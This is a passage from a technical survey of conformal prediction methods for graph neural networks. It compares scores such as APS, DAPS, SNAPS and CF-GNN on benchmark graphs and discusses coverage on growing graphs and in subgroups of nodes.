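| Coauthor Physics | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

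The conformal sets reached the target on all eight graphs. All the rescaling methods fell short on Cora, DBLP, PubMed and Amazon Computers, and CaGCN also narrowly missed on CiteSeer. Two further methods, vector scaling and ensemble temperature scaling, were within 0.3 points of the single temperature on every graph. On PubMed, the rescaled probabilities were still over-confident. The probabilities in each set built from them summed to more than 95%, so coverage would have been at least 95% if they were correct, but the sets missed the true label about twice as often as a user would expect.

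This result does not contradict the ECE of only about 1% that Hsu and colleagues measured on PubMed, whether they calibrated with a single temperature or with GATS. The two experiments used different splits, so they did not evaluate the same trained networks. ECE also assesses only the top label's probability, whereas the coverage of these sets depends on whether the combined probability of the leading labels is accurate. A low ECE therefore does not show that a set with a total probability of 95% will contain the true label 95% of the time.

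The comparison favoured the conformal method because its threshold was set using the calibration labels, while the rescaling methods had to use a fixed cutoff of 95%. A user could instead adjust that cutoff until the sets covered the right share of the calibration nodes. With the $n+1$ correction, this would be conformal prediction with the running total of the probabilities as the score. The results therefore show that the cutoff should come from labelled nodes and not from the probabilities alone, but they are no argument against rescaling a network's probabilities first.

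Coverage also varies between splits, which the averages don't show. With 1,000 calibration nodes, 1,000 test nodes and a 95% target, the standard deviation is about one point, so a single user of the conformal method would typically see coverage between 94% and 96%. The shortfalls of about three points on DBLP and five on PubMed are much larger than this variation, and they are averages over many splits, so an unlucky draw of nodes does not explain them.

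## Using the graph to make prediction sets smaller

The coverage guarantee holds for any score that uses no labels from the pool of calibration and test nodes, so researchers can look for the score that gives the smallest sets. They have tried averaging scores over linked nodes and training a second network to produce better scores. The reported gains depend heavily on the score they start from.

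### Two basic scores

The score in the previous section, one minus a label's probability, belongs to a method called threshold prediction sets (TPS). Adaptive prediction sets (APS) uses a running total instead. It sorts the classes from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities down to the label in question. If label $y$ has rank $r$, its scores are

$$s_{\text{TPS}}(y)=1-p_y,\qquad s_{\text{APS}}(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_{(i)}-u\,p_y.$$

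In the randomized version of APS, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the deterministic version, $u$ is zero.

For a paper with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the TPS scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the deterministic APS scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. With $u=0.5$, the randomized APS scores are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95.

Which labels end up in the set depends on the threshold, and so on the other papers. Suppose that 30% of a large collection has these probabilities, that the network gives the other 70% probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and that all the probabilities are correct. With a coverage target of 80%, the results are:

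| Score | Threshold | Set for the 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 paper | Coverage, confident papers | Coverage, uncertain papers | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPS | 0.40 | First label | 98% | 60% | 1.00 |
| APS, deterministic | 0.98 | First two labels | 98% | 90% | 1.30 |
| APS, randomized | 0.80 | First label, plus the second two thirds of the time | 80% | 80% | 1.07 |

Deterministic APS gives a paper with a confident prediction a score of 0.98 even when its top label is right. These papers are common enough to raise the threshold to 0.98, which brings overall coverage to 96% although the user asked for 80%. The random term spreads their scores between 0 and 0.98, which lowers the threshold. TPS gives the smallest sets, but it does so by including fewer labels for the uncertain papers, where the user most needs them. Maneriker and colleagues similarly found that TPS consistently gave the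 smallest sets on real graphs, often with less even coverage across classes.

Randomization has two drawbacks. A paper's set can change if the user draws new random numbers, and in this example the confident papers get an empty set 18% of the time.

### Averaging scores over neighbours

Diffusion adaptive prediction sets (DAPS), the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, mixes a node's APS scores with the average scores of its neighbours:

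$$\hat s(v,y)=(1-\lambda)\,s(v,y)+\frac{\lambda}{|N(v)|}\sum_{w\in N(v)}s(w,y)$$

Suppose the paper above has one neighbour, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. With $u=0.5$ throughout, the neighbour's scores are 0.45, 0.93 and 0.98. If $\lambda=0.5$, the paper's scores change from 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 to 0.38, 0.84 and 0.97. At a threshold of 0.8, the second label drops out of the prediction set. In practice the threshold also changes, because the calibration nodes get new scores.

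Coverage still holds because the formula uses the neighbours' scores for each candidate label, which come from the network's probabilities, and never their true labels. Tuning $\lambda$ requires labelled nodes, and those nodes can't also be used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues reported sets of similar or smaller size, and many more sets containing only the correct label. DAPS also works with a network that outputs only its top class, because combining that class with the neighbours' predictions gives a graded score.

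A node's neighbours are not the only nodes likely to share its label. Song, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity-Navigated Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks*, first ran a test that no user could repeat: they averaged each node's scores with those of other nodes known to have the same label. Set sizes fell sharply as they added more such nodes. Their method, SNAPS, approximates this by looking for nodes with similar features, whether or not an edge connects them:

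$$\hat s(v,y)=(1-\lambda-\mu)\,s(v,y)+\lambda\,\bar s_{\text{similar}}(v,y)+\mu\,\bar s_{\text{neighbours}}(v,y)$$

The second term averages over the $k$ nodes whose features have the highest cosine similarity to those of $v$, weighting each node by that similarity. It uses only features and predictions, so the coverage argument is the same as for DAPS.

Song and colleagues compared the methods on ten homophilous graphs with a 95% target. On most of them the network had only 20 training labels per class. DAPS and SNAPS used part of the calibration set, which had at most 1,000 nodes, to tune their weights. All methods had coverage of about 95%, with these average set sizes:

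| Graph | APS, randomized | DAPS | SNAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 2.42 | 1.92 | 1.68 |
| CiteSeer | 2.34 | 1.94 | 1.84 |
| PubMed | 1.79 | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| Amazon Computers | 3.95 | 2.13 | 1.98 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 4.30 | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| ogbn-products | 14.92 | 10.91 | 7.68 |

Across all ten graphs, the share of nodes whose prediction set contained only the true label rose from 40% with APS to 48% with DAPS and 52% with SNAPS. The more useful source of scores varies by graph. On Coauthor CS, using scores from similar nodes alone gave sets averaging 1.11 labels, compared with 1.37 using neighbours alone. On ogbn-arxiv, using similar nodes alone gave sets averaging 9.45 labels, more than twice the size of plain APS sets.

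Tuning the three weights made little difference. With each fixed at one third, Song and colleagues measured average set sizes of 1.74 labels on CoraML and 1.90 on CiteSeer. A user with few labelled nodes can therefore skip the tuning and use every calibration node to set the threshold.

### When neighbours disagree

If the neighbour in the example instead has probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, DAPS changes the paper's scores to 0.64, 0.84 and 0.70. At a threshold of 0.8, the third label enters the set, although the network gave it a probability of only 10%. This might be a useful correction on a homophilous graph, but on a heterophilous one it is noise, which also raises the threshold for the other nodes.

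Phan and Nguyen measured the damage in July 2026. With a 90% target, DAPS gave larger sets than plain randomized APS on six of ten graphs, by up to 10.6%. Their alternative, HeAD-CP, has three versions. The signed version replaces $\lambda$ with a weight for each node:

$$\gamma_v=\gamma_{\max}(2h_v-1),\qquad h_v=\frac{n_v+1}{|N(v)|+2}$$

Here $n_v$ is the number of neighbours with the same predicted label as $v$. If most neighbours have a different predicted label, $\gamma_v$ is negative and the formula moves the scores away from the neighbours' average. The paper in the example has one neighbour, whose predicted label is different, so $h_v=1/3$. With $\gamma_{\max}=0.5$ the weight is −1/6, and the scores become 0.19, 0.72 and 1.03. The third label is again excluded from the prediction set. A score above 1 is fine because the conformal step only ranks scores.

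Another version weights each edge separately, by

$$\rho(v,w)=\frac{p_v\cdot p_w-1/K}{1-1/K},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The agreeing neighbour gets a weight of 0.34 and the disagreeing one −0.30, so a node with mixed neighbours can move towards some and away from others. The remaining version starts from DAPS and adds extra smoothing where the network is confident and the neighbours' predictions agree. All three versions compute their weights from predictions alone, so they need no labels and keep the coverage guarantee.

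| Graph | Edge homophily | APS | DAPS | Signed | Edge-weighted | DAPS with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 0.05 | 8.54 | 9.40 | 8.49 | 8.54 | 9.37 |
| Texas | 0.06 | 2.88 | 3.18 | 2.86 | 2.88 | 3.18 |
| Chameleon | 0.23 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 3.05 | 3.02 | 3.14 |
| PubMed | 0.80 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Cora | 0.81 | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.49 |

On the six graphs where DAPS does harm, the best version of HeAD-CP improves on plain APS by less than 1%, so a user with a heterophilous graph would lose almost nothing by ignoring the edges at this stage.

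Phan and Nguyen also picked the best version for each graph after seeing the results. Their rule for choosing without labels found the best version on only three of the ten graphs and recovered two thirds of the possible gain over DAPS, a result that was not statistically significant. On Cora the rule picked the signed version, which gives larger sets than DAPS. Users could probably choose better with a small labelled sample, provided they don't also calibrate on it.

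### Training a second network to shrink the sets

CF-GNN learns how to use the neighbours instead of applying a fixed averaging rule. Huang and colleagues pass the class probabilities of a trained network to a second graph neural network, which outputs corrected probabilities. They train the second network to make the prediction sets small.

An ordinary set size is useless for this training, because it jumps whenever a label crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Huang and colleagues therefore set aside some of the calibration nodes and divide them into two groups. A smooth approximation of the conformal step computes a threshold $\hat\eta$ on one group, and each label of each node in the other group then counts as partly inside its set:

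$$c_{i,k}=\sigma\Bigl(\frac{\hat\eta-s(i,k)}{\tau}\Bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ controls the smoothness. (Huang and colleagues reverse the difference, which suits a score where high values mean a good fit.) With a threshold of 0.8 and $\tau=0.1$, the scores 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 count as 0.99, 0.62 and 0.18. Their total, 1.80, stands in for the true size of 2, and training can reduce it gradually. The loss is the average of these values.

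Coverage holds because none of these nodes takes part in the final calibration, which therefore has fewer nodes to work with.

With a 95% target, CF-GNN reduced set sizes by an average of 54% across eight graphs. The reductions ranged from 19% on PubMed to 74% on CiteSeer. On Cora, the average set size fell from 3.80 labels to 1.76.

### How much of the gain came from a weak baseline

Huang and colleagues compared CF-GNN with deterministic APS. Maneriker and colleagues repeated the comparison on CoraML and reproduced the large gain, but most of it disappeared when they used randomized APS to build the final sets. When CF-GNN used randomized APS in both training and testing, its sets were still slightly smaller than those of plain randomized APS on most graphs, but it needed a second network.

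Results from separate studies support the same conclusion. The next table compares Huang and colleagues' figures with those Song and colleagues obtained using randomized APS without a correction network. Both used a 95% target and a graph convolutional network, but Huang and colleagues trained on 20% of the nodes and Song and colleagues on 20 nodes per class.

| Graph | APS, deterministic (Huang) | CF-GNN (Huang) | APS, randomized (Song) |
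|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 3.80 | 1.76 | 2.42 |
| PubMed | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.79 |
| Amazon Computers | 3.56 | 1.81 | 3.95 |
| Amazon Photos | 3.79 | 1.66 | 1.89 |
| Coauthor CS | 7.79 | 2.95 | 1.91 |
| Coauthor Physics | 3.11 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

On Coauthor CS, the random term shrank the prediction sets more than the second network did, even though the underlying classifier was trained on far fewer labels. CF-GNN does clearly better on Amazon Computers and PubMed, but the difference in training labels may explain part of the gap.

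Huang and colleagues' ablation also suggests that the baseline was easy to beat. On Cora, a correction network that ignored the edges reduced the sets to 2.35 labels, about 70% of CF-GNN's reduction. They also adjusted the cutoff for GATS, the per-node temperature method, until its sets reached 95% coverage. Those sets averaged 1.82 labels, almost the same as CF-GNN's.

CF-GNN is also unreliable when labels are scarce. Maneriker and colleagues tested it with 10 to 80 labels per class in each of the training, validation and calibration sets, and found there was often too little data to train a second network. CF-GNN could still help on graphs with many classes, such as CoraFull and ogbn-products.

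Where labels are plentiful, computing time is now less of an obstacle. The original code processed the whole graph in each of 1,000 training rounds. Maneriker and colleagues trained on small batches of nodes, which needed only 50 rounds, and stored the first network's outputs instead of recomputing them. These changes made training 3.7 times faster on ogbn-arxiv and 20 times faster on Coauthor CS. On ogbn-products, which has 2.4 million nodes, the new version finished, while the original ran out of memory. Set sizes changed little on most graphs, though on CoraFull the average rose from 6.8 to 8.0 labels, with wide variation between runs.

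### Counting the wrong labels

Two methods with the same coverage include the true label equally often, so any difference in set size must come from wrong labels. Maneriker and colleagues turned this into a test that a user can run before deployment. With $K$ classes, the expected set size is

$$\mathbb{E}|C(X)|=P(\text{true label in set})+(K-1)\,P(\text{random wrong label in set}).$$

The test replaces the true label of each calibration node with a random wrong one and finds the share of these wrong labels that score above the threshold. Call this share $\alpha_c$, since it plays the same role for wrong labels as the error rate $\alpha$ does for true ones. A method with a high $\alpha_c$ keeps more wrong labels out. The theorem states that if

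$$\alpha_c^{A}-\alpha_c^{B}\ge\frac{2}{n+1}$$

for $n$ calibration nodes, then score $A$ gives sets that are no larger on average than those of score $B$. As $n$ grows, the difference in average size approaches $(K-1)(\alpha_c^{A}-\alpha_c^{B})$.

Suppose one score excludes 90% of wrong labels and another excludes 85%. With 999 calibration nodes, the theorem requires a difference of only 0.002, so it applies easily. The better score makes each set smaller by about 0.3 labels on average with 7 classes and by nearly 2 with 40. This explains why randomization helped most on graphs with many classes.

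Maneriker and colleagues describe randomized APS as provably giving smaller prediction sets than deterministic APS, but the proof requires a condition that depends on the data. The scores on CoraFull met this condition by a wide margin. As with any tuning, anyone who checks the condition to choose between scores should use nodes outside the final calibration set.

### Reweighting by predicted error

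In *Residual Reweighted Conformal Prediction for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2025) introduce RR-GNN, which trains a second network to predict the first network's errors, or residuals. For classification, these are the differences between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as a one for the correct class and zeros for the others. RR-GNN divides a node's scores by its predicted residual, so the prediction sets can grow where large errors are likely and shrink elsewhere. It also groups densely linked nodes into clusters and computes a separate threshold for each.

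The two networks train alternately, the first on the training nodes and the second on the validation nodes. Neither uses the calibration labels, and the clusters depend only on the edges, so coverage should hold within each cluster. The method uses a lot of labels, though. Zhang and colleagues used 30% of the nodes for training, 30% for validation and 20% for calibration, which left only 20% for testing.

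The RR-GNN study compared RR-GNN with its own runs of CF-GNN, using four base networks and a 95% coverage target. On Cora, prediction sets averaged 1.59 to 1.62 labels with RR-GNN and 1.63 to 1.66 with CF-GNN. The difference was much larger on Amazon Computers, where the averages were 2.55 to 2.77 with RR-GNN and 3.14 to 3.83 with CF-GNN. But Huang and colleagues had reported 1.81 for CF-GNN on that graph, so the CF-GNN rerun was unusually weak. Two of RR-GNN's four results on Amazon Computers also missed the coverage target, at 94.2% and 93.5%, and it is easier to keep sets small when coverage is lower. Two of the study's tables attribute the same CF-GNN figures to different base networks, which makes any single comparison hard to interpret.

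A similar problem affects the results for a method that trains its second network on the rank of the true label. Wang, Zhou and Luo (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness of Graph Neural Networks with Rank-Based Conformal Training*, report an average of 1.20 labels per prediction set for this method on Amazon Computers, against 1.81 for CF-GNN. Their table gives the target coverage as 90%, but four of its five CF-GNN figures are identical to those Huang and colleagues reported for 95%. The rank-based method may therefore have smaller sets partly because it had an easier target.

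### Sets with no labels

At least 1% of CF-GNN's prediction sets on CiteSeer were empty, because the average size could not otherwise be as low as 0.99 labels. That average looks like the best result in its comparison, but an empty set always misses the true label. Coverage was 95.3%, so at most 4.7% of the sets were empty.

Empty sets appear when the network's top label is right at least about as often as the target requires. A network that is right 98% of the time exceeds a 95% target with one label per node, and a conformal method can bring coverage down to 95% only by leaving some sets empty. Huang and colleagues first describe APS as adding labels until their total probability reaches the threshold, which would always return at least one label. The average set size of 0.99 therefore implies that the experiment used the rule in their theorem, which keeps only labels that score at or below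 the threshold.

The meaning of an empty set depends on the score. TPS leaves a set empty when even the top label has a low probability, so the node deserves a closer look. APS leaves a set empty when the top label's probability is above the threshold, which happens to the nodes the network is most sure about. An empty set does not mean that the node belongs to an unknown class under either score.

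The simplest remedy is to return the top label whenever the set would be empty. This can raise coverage but not lower it, and it keeps the average set size from falling below one. A user could also set a higher coverage target. An average size of 0.99 is no improvement on returning one label for every node, and neither is the 0.97 that Wang and colleagues reported on CiteSeer.

### Matching the method to the labels

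Every method needs labels to train the network and a random sample of labels to set the threshold. The methods differ in what they need beyond that:

| Method | Additional labels |
|---|---|
| TPS, randomized APS | None |
| DAPS, SNAPS or one version of HeAD-CP, with fixed weights | None |
| DAPS or SNAPS, with tuned weights | A part of the calibration set |
| CF-GNN | A part of the calibration set large enough to train a network |
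| RR-GNN | A large validation set, and enough calibration nodes in every cluster |

With only a few dozen labels per class, randomized APS is the sensible starting point, and SNAPS with equal weights is likely to improve on it if the graph is homophilous. If the labelled nodes show that neighbours usually have different labels, leaving the scores unsmoothed is safer. The calibration nodes should still be a random sample. Maneriker and colleagues took equal numbers from each class in their tests with few labels, and acknowledge that this may break exchangeability.

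A user with several hundred spare labels can tune the weights or compare DAPS, SNAPS and HeAD-CP on a separate sample. CF-GNN is worth trying when a large share of the graph has labels, as in the tests where Maneriker and colleagues used 65% to 75% of the nodes for training, validation and calibration. It should use randomized APS throughout, and the user should check that it beats randomized APS alone.

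RR-GNN needs the most labelled data, since Zhang and colleagues used labels for 80% of the nodes. For a coverage target of 95%, each cluster also needs at least 19 calibration nodes before its threshold can exclude anything from a prediction set, so a graph with 20 clusters needs at least 380 calibration nodes, with at least 19 in each cluster.

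## Coverage on growing graphs and in parts of a graph

The guarantee for a fixed graph is an average over the whole pool of nodes, and it holds only while the graph stays the same. Real graphs grow, and many users care more about one part of a graph than about the average.

### How new nodes make an old threshold wrong

Messages from new papers change the scores of the papers they cite in the calibration set. A user who keeps the old threshold therefore compares scores computed on the new graph with a threshold computed on the old one.

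On a homophilous graph, the mismatch usually makes the sets too large. New neighbours mostly share a node's label, so they tend to raise the probability of the true label and lower its score. The earlier example had 19 calibration papers and a threshold of 0.74, the 18th smallest score. Suppose that after a year of growth, the 18th smallest score for the same papers is 0.60. A paper with label probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 gets two labels at the old threshold and one at the new one. Keeping the old threshold would therefore push coverage above the target, but the sets would be larger than necessary and the user would no longer know the actual coverage rate.

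### Calibrating on the neighbourhood

Clarkson's method, NAPS, gives each calibration node a weight $w_i$ that depends on its distance from the new node. In the basic version, nodes within one or two steps have a weight of 1 and all others have 0. Two variants use $1/k$ or $2^{-k}$ for a node $k$ steps away. The threshold is the smallest score $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i\le q}w_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

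Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues had shown that weighted thresholds of this kind keep a weaker guarantee without exchangeability:

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data and its distribution after the new node and calibration node $i$ swap places. It ranges from 0, when the swap makes no difference, to at most 1. With 20 calibration nodes in the neighbourhood and a 90% target, the bound guarantees 85.2% coverage if every $d_i$ is 0.05, but only 61.4% if every $d_i$ is 0.3. Nobody can calculate these distances for a real graph, so users don't know which guarantee applies. The bound also assumes weights fixed in advance, whereas the NAPS weights depend on where the new node's links happen to fall.

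Clarkson supports NAPS with a graph of two equally large communities whose nodes follow different distributions, a distance $d$ apart. Calibrating on every node gives a bound of $d/2$ on lost coverage. Calibrating on direct neighbours gives a bound of about $2d/13$ if, for example, a typical node has ten neighbours in its own community and two in the other. Clarkson concludes that NAPS loses less coverage whenever its bound is lower, but the proof only compares upper bounds, and the method with the lower bound could still lose more coverage.

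In tests with a 90% target on Reddit2, a large graph of forum posts, NAPS reached 89.5% coverage with 1.59 labels per set, and plain randomized APS reached 92.8% with 2.02. On Flickr, a graph of photographs, NAPS reached 90.4% with 4.01 labels per set, and plain APS reached 91.5% with 4.22. The calibration and evaluation nodes came from a random split, so on a fixed graph plain APS should also reach about 90%. Its higher coverage on Reddit2 is puzzling.

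Clarkson recommends NAPS only for large homophilous graphs with dense neighbourhoods. In a sparse graph, most new nodes have too few labelled nodes nearby for NAPS to exclude any label at a 90% coverage target. This is probably why NAPS-U returned all 40 labels on ogbn-arxiv.

### Recomputing the calibration scores

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found a simpler fix. Whenever users want a prediction, they rerun the network on the current graph, recompute the scores of all the calibration nodes, and set a new threshold from those scores. This requires no new labels or retraining.

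The repair restores the full guarantee if the arrivals are node-exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely. A later node is then no more likely to link to a calibration node than to a test node. Its message enters the sums at both kinds of node and shifts their scores, but the scores remain exchangeable as long as they come from the same graph. The user can predict a node's label on arrival or at any later time, but the choice of time must not depend on the prediction sets. Someone who watches a node's set change over several weeks and keeps the smallest version loses the guarantee.

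Under node-exchangeability, the order of the nodes doesn't affect how likely any pair is to be linked, so a node's number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the graph. A node with four neighbours in a graph of 1,000 nodes would have about 400 in a graph of 100,000. Real networks are much sparser, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also treat edge-exchangeable graphs, in which edges arrive in random order and each node appears with its first edge. A node with ten edges then has about ten times as many chances to appear early as a node with one edge, so the calibration set contains too many well-connected nodes. They correct for this by weighting each calibration node by one divided by its current degree.

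Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested both versions with a graph convolutional network, a 90% coverage target and predictions made on arrival. The table shows how far average coverage was from 90%, in percentage points. With the old scores, coverage was too high, so the 5.9 for CoraML means coverage of about 96%.

| Graph | Nodes arrive: old scores | Nodes arrive: recomputed | Edges arrive: old scores | Edges arrive: recomputed | Edges arrive: recomputed and weighted |
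|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 5.9 | 0.3 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| CiteSeer | 4.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| PubMed | 4.6 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Amazon Computers | 6.4 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon Photos | 3.5 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Coauthor CS | 4.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Coauthor Physics | 2.7 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

For node arrivals, the remaining gaps are about what chance would produce. PubMed had only 60 calibration nodes, so an average over ten sequences has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. For edge arrivals, the gap of 3.0 points on Coauthor CS is too large to be due to chance, with about 300 calibration edges and 15 sequences. The weighting seems to remove only part of the bias there.

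A network that ignored the edges kept its coverage even with the old scores, which confirms that message passing causes the shift. On Flickr and Reddit2, the old and recomputed scores gave similar coverage when nodes arrived at random, so the problem is more serious on some graphs than on others.

These experiments took finished graphs and drew the order of arrival at random, which makes the assumption true by design. In a real collection, papers arrive by date, and new subjects appear that are not represented in the calibration papers. Recomputing the scores corrects for the new messages but not for a change in the kind of papers arriving. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a real graph satisfies either form of exchangeability.

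### Where the misses fall

Even on a graph that never changes, 90% coverage can hide a region where the sets often fail. Suppose that 500 of 700 test papers are in a densely linked core and 200 are on the outskirts:

| Region | Papers | Coverage | Sets with the true label | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 500 | 98% | 490 | 10 |
| Outskirts | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| Whole graph | 700 | 90% | 630 | 70 |

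The outskirts of the graph contain fewer than a third of the papers but 60 of the 70 misses, so someone who works only on papers there gets three times the stated error rate.

Huang and colleagues looked for such regions on Cora by measuring worst-slice coverage. A slice is a group of nodes with similar values of some feature, and the measure is the coverage in the worst slice. They used the papers' own features and several measures of position in the graph. One was PageRank, which is roughly the share of time that a random walk spends at a node. Another was betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node. With a 95% target, the results were:

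| Feature that defines the slices | Plain conformal sets | CF-GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Papers' own features | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Links among a node's neighbours | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Degree | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Betweenness | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| PageRank | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Overall coverage was 95% for both methods, but the plain sets missed the true label 22% of the time in the worst PageRank slice. A check based on the papers' own features would have shown no problem with the plain sets. With a 90% target, coverage in the worst PageRank slice was 71% for the plain sets and 87% for CF-GNN.

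CF-GNN is trained to make sets small, without regard to coverage in slices, so this improvement is a side effect. Huang and colleagues suspect that it comes from correcting for the correlation between neighbours, but they have not proved this, and the improvement might not appear on another graph. The plain sets also used deterministic APS. In the earlier example, the random term evened out coverage between confident and uncertain papers, so randomized APS might have closed some of the gap without a second network.

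Calibrating on neighbours should also help with this problem. Clarkson divided the test graphs into neighbourhoods of at least 30 nodes and recorded how far coverage in any neighbourhood strayed from 90%. The largest gap on Reddit2 was 8.4 points for plain APS and 5.2 for NAPS, and on Flickr it was 8.0 and 5.9.

### A separate threshold for each class

No method can guarantee coverage at every value of the features, but a guarantee for each class is possible. The user computes one threshold per class, from the calibration nodes with that true label, and includes label $y$ in a set if its score is at or below the threshold for $y$. The rank argument then applies within each class:

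$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\mid Y=y\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every class } y$$

The sets usually become larger. The introduction had an example with 95% coverage for theory papers and 70% for database papers. Suppose that a network produces this result on 1,000 papers as follows:

| True topic | Papers | Probability given to the true topic |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 760 | 0.9 |
| Theory | 40 | 0.3 |
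| Databases | 140 | 0.7 |
| Databases | 60 | 0.1 |

With one TPS threshold and a 90% target, every paper gets one label. Raising coverage for databases to 90% requires adding the correct label for 40 of the 60 database papers that the network misclassifies as theory. The network gives these 60 the same probabilities as 760 theory papers, so two thirds of all 820 must also get the label "databases". Coverage for theory can then fall to 90%. With ties broken at random, the average set grows from 1.0 to 1.5 labels, while overall coverage stays at 90%.

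Maneriker and colleagues found that the drawback was usually small on real graphs and absent on PubMed. Classwise thresholds brought average coverage over the classes close to the target on Amazon Computers and ogbn-arxiv, where a single TPS threshold did worse. They recommend the method as a standard baseline and note that most work on graphs has overlooked it.

The more serious drawback is the number of labels required, because each class needs nine calibration nodes of its own for a 90% coverage target. If a class makes up 0.1% of the graph, a random sample needs about 9,000 nodes to include nine from that class. With fewer than nine, the rare label appears in every prediction set.

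### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

GLocalCP, the method of Xu and colleagues, does not assume exchangeability. Instead it requires the true label of each node soon after the prediction, and it uses every hit and miss to adjust the threshold. For the $n$-th node, with vector $z_n$, the set contains every label $y$ that satisfies

$$\frac{s(z_n,y)}{r_n}\le q_n+g_n(z_n).$$

The score $s$ is one minus the label's probability. The number $r_n$, between 0.4 and 1 in the experiments, is larger when repeated predictions with dropout disagree, which makes the set larger for uncertain nodes. The threshold has a global part $q_n$ and a local correction $g_n$, which depends on the node's vector. When the label arrives, the error signal $\epsilon_n$ is $1-\alpha$ after a miss and $-\alpha$ after a hit, and the updates are

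$$q_{n+1}=q_n+\eta\,\epsilon_n,\qquad g_{n+1}(z)=g_n(z)+\eta\,\epsilon_n\,k(z,z_n).$$

With a 90% target and the experiments' step size of $\eta=0.05$, a miss raises the global part by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero with distance. A miss therefore raises the threshold by another 0.045 for nodes with the same vector as the missed node, but by only another 0.006 for nodes at a distance of 1.

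The proof that coverage approaches the target starts by adding up the updates. If $q_1=0$, then after $N$ predictions

$$\text{miss rate}-\alpha=\frac{q_{N+1}}{\eta N}.$$

Xu and colleagues show that $q_{N+1}$ grows no faster than $\sqrt N$, because a very high threshold produces only hits and a very low one only misses. The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$ for any sequence of nodes, however the graph changes. A second theorem gives the same rate for the local gap, which is the difference between the miss rate among similar nodes and the target.

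Both bounds are loose. With the experimental settings, the overall bound is about $9.6/\sqrt N$, which allows a gap of 21 percentage points after 2,000 predictions and 2.5 points after 150,000. The local bound is about 3,000 times larger, so it excludes no possible gap until roughly a billion predictions. It also assumes an exact similarity function, while the experiments used a faster approximation.

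The measured results were much better than the bounds. Xu and colleagues tested GLocalCP on seven graphs, both for classifying nodes and for predicting links, and average coverage was between 90.0% and 90.2% in all 14 cases. To isolate the effect of the local correction, they also ran the same method without it. The table gives the largest local gap, in percentage points:

| Graph | Nodes, global only | Nodes, GLocalCP | Links, global only | Links, GLocalCP |
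|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| CiteSeer | 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| PubMed | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Computers | 6.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Roman Empire | 4.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Amazon Ratings | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

The local correction helped every time, but the test is biased towards it, because Xu and colleagues measured the local gap with the same similarity function that the correction is designed to balance. Coverage by class, or by PageRank as in Huang and colleagues' test, could still be uneven. Scaling by $r_n$ reduced set sizes without changing coverage. The clearest reduction was on ogbn-arxiv, from 13.9 labels to 10.6.

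A long-run coverage guarantee doesn't give the probability that the next prediction set contains the true label. Suppose that papers on a new subject start to arrive, and that their true labels need a threshold 0.45 higher than the current one. Each miss raises the threshold by at most 0.09, so the first five sets are all wrong. Over 10,000 predictions, five extra misses change coverage by only 0.05 percentage points, so the guarantee still holds, but a user who needed one of those five answers gets no warning. The method also needs true labels soon after each prediction, because the threshold stays out of date until they arrive, which can take months.

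### Links

In link prediction, each case is a pair of nodes and there are only two labels, "link" and "no link". A prediction set with both labels means the method cannot decide. The main difficulty is choosing the pairs. Cora has about 3.7 million possible pairs and 5,278 edges, or 693 unlinked pairs for every linked one. Experiments therefore use a sample of the unlinked pairs, and the result depends on the size of the sample and which pairs are in it.

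Suppose a threshold covers 60% of the true links and 93% of the unlinked pairs. Overall coverage is 90% when there are ten unlinked pairs for every link, but 76.5% when there are equal numbers of each. Separate thresholds for the two labels would keep coverage at its target at any ratio, as long as the links and the unlinked pairs encountered in use each resemble those in the calibration set.

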